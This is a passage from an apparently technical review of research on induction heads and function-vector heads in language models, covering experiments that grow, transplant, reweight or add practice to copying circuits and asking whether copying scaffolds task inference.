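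Each duplication adds one new copy of every original layer, so each original head ends up with nine versions. Heads 2.9 and 2.10 together have 18 versions in a model with 576 heads, and more than half of the 18 finished among the top 12 heads for induction. So copies of an early induction head often stayed induction heads, even after long separate training in different layers.

The 12 strongest FV heads descend from eight of the original heads. Four come from head 3.15 and two from 3.13, so the other six must each come from a different head. At most one can therefore come from each of the early induction heads 2.9 and 2.10, so at most two of the 18 versions of these heads became top FV heads.

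This doesn't rule out head conversion, because tracing back from the final induction heads misses any early induction head whose copies all changed function. Heads 3.13 and 3.15 could be examples, but the researchers don't report early induction scores for them. They probably have the data, since they scored all the heads at each checkpoint to find the top 2 per cent.

Growth may favour copying partly because the model starts shallow. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to label images. The labels changed with every sequence, so only the labelled examples in the prompt could give the answer. A grown model and a looped model learned this earlier than a normal 12-layer model, but so did a normal four-layer model. The experiment measured accuracy, not task encoding, and a network can solve the problem by copying the label of the matching image.

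### Stronger induction, lower FV scores

By the end of training, the grown and looped 3B models compared with the normal one as follows:

| Model | Induction score | FV score | Few-shot performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grown | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Looped | About the same | Slightly higher | About the same |

The grown model's FV scores peaked above the normal model's but ended below them. The researchers don't say whether the scores started to rise earlier. Early duplications temporarily lowered both the induction and FV scores, and the grown model initially did worse than the normal model on few-shot tasks. These results therefore give no evidence that stronger induction made FV heads emerge earlier.

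The grown model may have encoded tasks at least as well despite its lower final FV scores, since it did better on few-shot tasks. Duplication may have spread one head's effect over several copies, lowering the score of each. As an invented example, suppose that one head's output raises the probability of the right answer by 0.04 in a normal model, and that four copies share this effect equally in a grown one. If their effects add up, replacing the output of one copy would raise the probability by only 0.01. Sharing doesn't lower the induction score in this way, because each copy can attend fully to the induction target whatever the others do. Replacing the outputs of all the copies at once and measuring their combined effect would test this explanation.

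Growing a model changes more than its induction heads. It duplicates every head in the copied layers, including any that already carry task information, and uses an estimated 26 per cent less computation for training. The grown model also scored slightly higher on nine multiple-choice benchmarks, at 62.9 per cent against 61.3, so its few-shot advantage may partly reflect a better model overall. Each kind of model was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

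### Which heads the finished models rely on

The researchers then repeated Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, removing 1 to 20 per cent of heads. In all three models, as in the earlier results, removing FV heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the normal model did. Removing larger shares of these heads reduced few-shot performance and the token-loss difference more in the grown and looped models than in the normal one. The effect of removing FV heads varied with model type and size.

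With 9 per cent of heads removed, the effects of removing FV heads and induction heads also depended on position in the text. After the first few tokens, removing FV heads initially hurt predictions more, but the damage then levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In the grown and looped models, removing induction heads eventually did more damage, but in the normal model FV heads remained more important throughout.

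However, the researchers removed 51 induction heads in this test, or 9 per cent of heads, and spared only the top 11 FV heads. The 51 could therefore include many heads with fairly high FV scores, especially in a grown model whose task encoding is spread over many copies. Removing these heads might explain some of the apparent reliance on induction heads for few-shot tasks.

The grown model's larger token-loss difference is also partly misleading. Its loss fell more between the 50th and 500th tokens because it predicted early tokens worse than the normal model did. It was still slightly behind at the 500th token and caught up only around the 1,000th.

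### Transplanting an induction circuit

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, changed the timing of copying more directly by starting a model with an induction circuit already in place. They first trained a "donor" model with 127 million parameters on a small amount of text. They then gave it a new tokeniser and new random weights for reading and predicting tokens, but kept the trained layers in between, including the attention heads. They trained the resulting model on different English text. A baseline model started the same training from random weights.

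Early in runs of 100 million words, a model that started from an English donor reached a perplexity about 30 per cent below the baseline's. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so this is a difference of about 0.36 nats.) The gain peaked while only that model had induction heads. Most of it disappeared as the baseline formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words into training.

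The donor's knowledge of English wasn't the main reason for this. In shorter runs of 10 million words, the best English donor lowered perplexity by 45 per cent, while Turkish and German donors lowered it by 37 and 35 per cent. Even a donor trained only on sequences of grammatical tags, such as "noun" and "verb", lowered it by 20 per cent.

To find out which parts mattered, Fittschen and colleagues copied selected parts of an English donor into an otherwise random model. They then trained it on 30 million words and measured how much of the full donor's gain it achieved:

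| Starting point | Share of the donor's gain |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 only | 14% |
| Layer 0 and six random heads | 37% |
| Layer 0 and two previous-token heads | 64% |
| Layer 0, two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 79% |
| Induction circuit built by hand | 102% |

The reverse experiment kept the donor but gave the circuit's parts new random weights, and only 6 per cent of the gain remained. The two previous-token heads mattered a lot on their own, perhaps because a model that has them can quickly learn the rest of the circuit. These heads may also improve predictions in ways unrelated to copying.

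The hand-built version is the best evidence that the benefit comes from the circuit and not from something else in the donor's weights. The researchers copied no weights from the donor, although they used measurements of how its circuit worked. They set weights so that three heads in layer 0 copied the current token and the same layer's feedforward part wrote a constant signal at each position. Two previous-token heads used that signal to attend one position back, and four later heads matched the current token against the tokens passed forward.

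### Does an early start in copying last?

The English donor's perplexity advantage had shrunk to about 4 per cent by 100 million words, and in runs of 300 million words it was 0.8 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. When the researchers trained the same donor further in three different ways, its circuit survived, with the induction heads in almost the same positions, so the advantage faded because the baseline caught up.

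A donor without induction heads had a more lasting effect. Fittschen and colleagues trained it on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language in which every opening bracket must eventually close. The advantage from this donor peaked at only about 15 per cent, before any of the models had induction heads, but was still 3 per cent over the baseline at 300 million words.

Even that kind of benefit may fade with further training. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) tested bracket languages and other synthetic data in models with 336 million parameters. Starting with this data helped when the models were then trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but the advantage was gone by 1 billion. Part of the gain reported in earlier work also depended on how the baseline's weights were randomly initialized. Stern and colleagues didn't study induction heads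 or task encoding.

The fading gain is weaker evidence about the scaffold hypothesis than it might seem, because Fittschen and colleagues measured only perplexity, not few-shot performance or FV scores. Few tokens in ordinary text require a model to infer a task from examples, so two models could have almost the same perplexity even if one had formed FV heads much sooner.

The runs may also have been too short for FV heads to form. Three hundred million words is about 420 million tokens, whereas FV scores in Pythia started to rise at about 34 billion tokens. The comparison is rough because Fittschen and colleagues used much smaller batches and so took more training steps per token.

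Their hand-built circuit, whose induction heads score between 0.74 and 0.81 before any training, would be a good starting point for a direct test. One could train this model and a baseline until FV heads formed in both, then compare when their FV scores rose and check whether the built-in induction heads became FV heads. A third model with only the previous-token heads built in would show whether any benefit required copying.

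### Changing how much training rewards repetition

Other researchers have changed the timing of induction heads through the training data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used an attention-only transformer with two layers and 3 million parameters. They first estimated how each of its 16 heads would respond if individual training tokens counted slightly more in the loss. One of the main patterns in these responses separated tokens that complete a repeated sequence from most other tokens. If *z* is a token's value on this pattern, with large negative values for repeats, the new weight of the token in the loss is

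$$w(z) = 1 + (a-1)\,\min\!\big(1,\ \max(0,\,-z/2)\big)$$

Tokens with *z* above 0 keep a weight of 1, and those below −2 get a weight of *a*. With *a* = 4, for example, a token at *z* = −1 counts 2.5 times as much as normal.

Wang and Murfet trained four models for each of four values of *a*:

- With *a* = 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form.
- With *a* = 1, which is ordinary training, models typically formed one induction head and sometimes two.
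- With *a* = 2, induction heads formed earlier and reached higher induction scores.
- With *a* = 4, they also formed earlier and stronger, and models often had three.

Previous-token heads followed a similar pattern, which makes it harder to test the scaffold hypothesis with this method. Even if task inference doesn't depend on copying, suppressing repeats might hurt it by weakening previous-token heads.

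More induction didn't make the models better at predicting ordinary text. In a comparison of one model from each group, ordinary training gave the lowest loss on the original data and *a* = 0 the highest. This is unsurprising, since the other models had trained on a different balance of tokens. Wang and Murfet measured attention patterns, the heads' responses to data and the loss, but not task encoding. A two-layer model this small may be unable to do many of the tasks used to compute the FV score.

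Wang and Murfet's results look inconsistent with those of Lee and colleagues, who found that very early extra weight on repeats hindered induction heads in a model of the same size. This may be because Wang and Murfet kept the extra weight throughout training, so later benefits could have outweighed any early harm. Lee and colleagues didn't measure task encoding either.

In larger models, a delay may be hard to maintain. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated which training samples did most to strengthen an induction head in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. They then removed up to 10 per cent of samples from the loss or repeated them. The most influential samples were highly repetitive, and many contained LaTeX or XML code. Removing these samples delayed the formation of induction heads and repeating them sped it up, while removing or repeating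 random samples had little effect. But the models' induction scores eventually reached similar levels either way.

The token-loss difference changed along with the induction scores, which Chen and colleagues take as causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. But Şahin and colleagues' results suggest that this measure can change simply because a model copies better or worse. Chen and colleagues didn't measure FV scores or any other form of task encoding. Continuing their runs could test whether a delay in copying also delays FV heads, but they intervened only around the time induction heads form, and a delay of a few hundred steps would be hard to detect in FV scores that rise gradually over many thousands.

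### More practice at copying, but no clear few-shot gain

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did test whether more copying improves few-shot performance, although they didn't measure FV scores either. They trained models with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, and mixed short copying exercises into the ordinary text. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, an exercise came before about half of the text samples, and this share fell steadily to zero. All models of the same size trained for the same number of steps.

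On 19 of the tasks that Todd and colleagues used, models whose training included copying practice did about as well as normal ones at the two smaller sizes, but the normal model was clearly better at 1 billion parameters.

The copying exercises didn't clearly strengthen induction in the largest models, so the result at that size is weaker evidence about copying than it seems. Of the heads that Sabry and Belz selected for each model, 12 had a positive induction score in the normal 1B model, compared with six in the model trained with copying exercises. The normal model also had stronger induction heads in earlier layers.

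The smaller models are a better test because the exercises did produce slightly more induction heads in them, and induction appeared two or three layers earlier in the network. These measurements come from finished models, so they don't show that the heads formed earlier in training. Few-shot performance still didn't improve, which is some evidence against the idea that extra copying helps.

But the exercises also replaced some of the ordinary text. In the 130-million-parameter models, perplexity on ordinary text was 25.8 with the copying exercises and 21.8 without them. A small benefit from copying could have cancelled out the harm from seeing less text. Sabry and Belz also trained models on exercises in which the second run of tokens was reversed, which raised perplexity by about as much. Comparing those models with the normal-copying models on each task would be a fairer test of whether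 copying itself helped.
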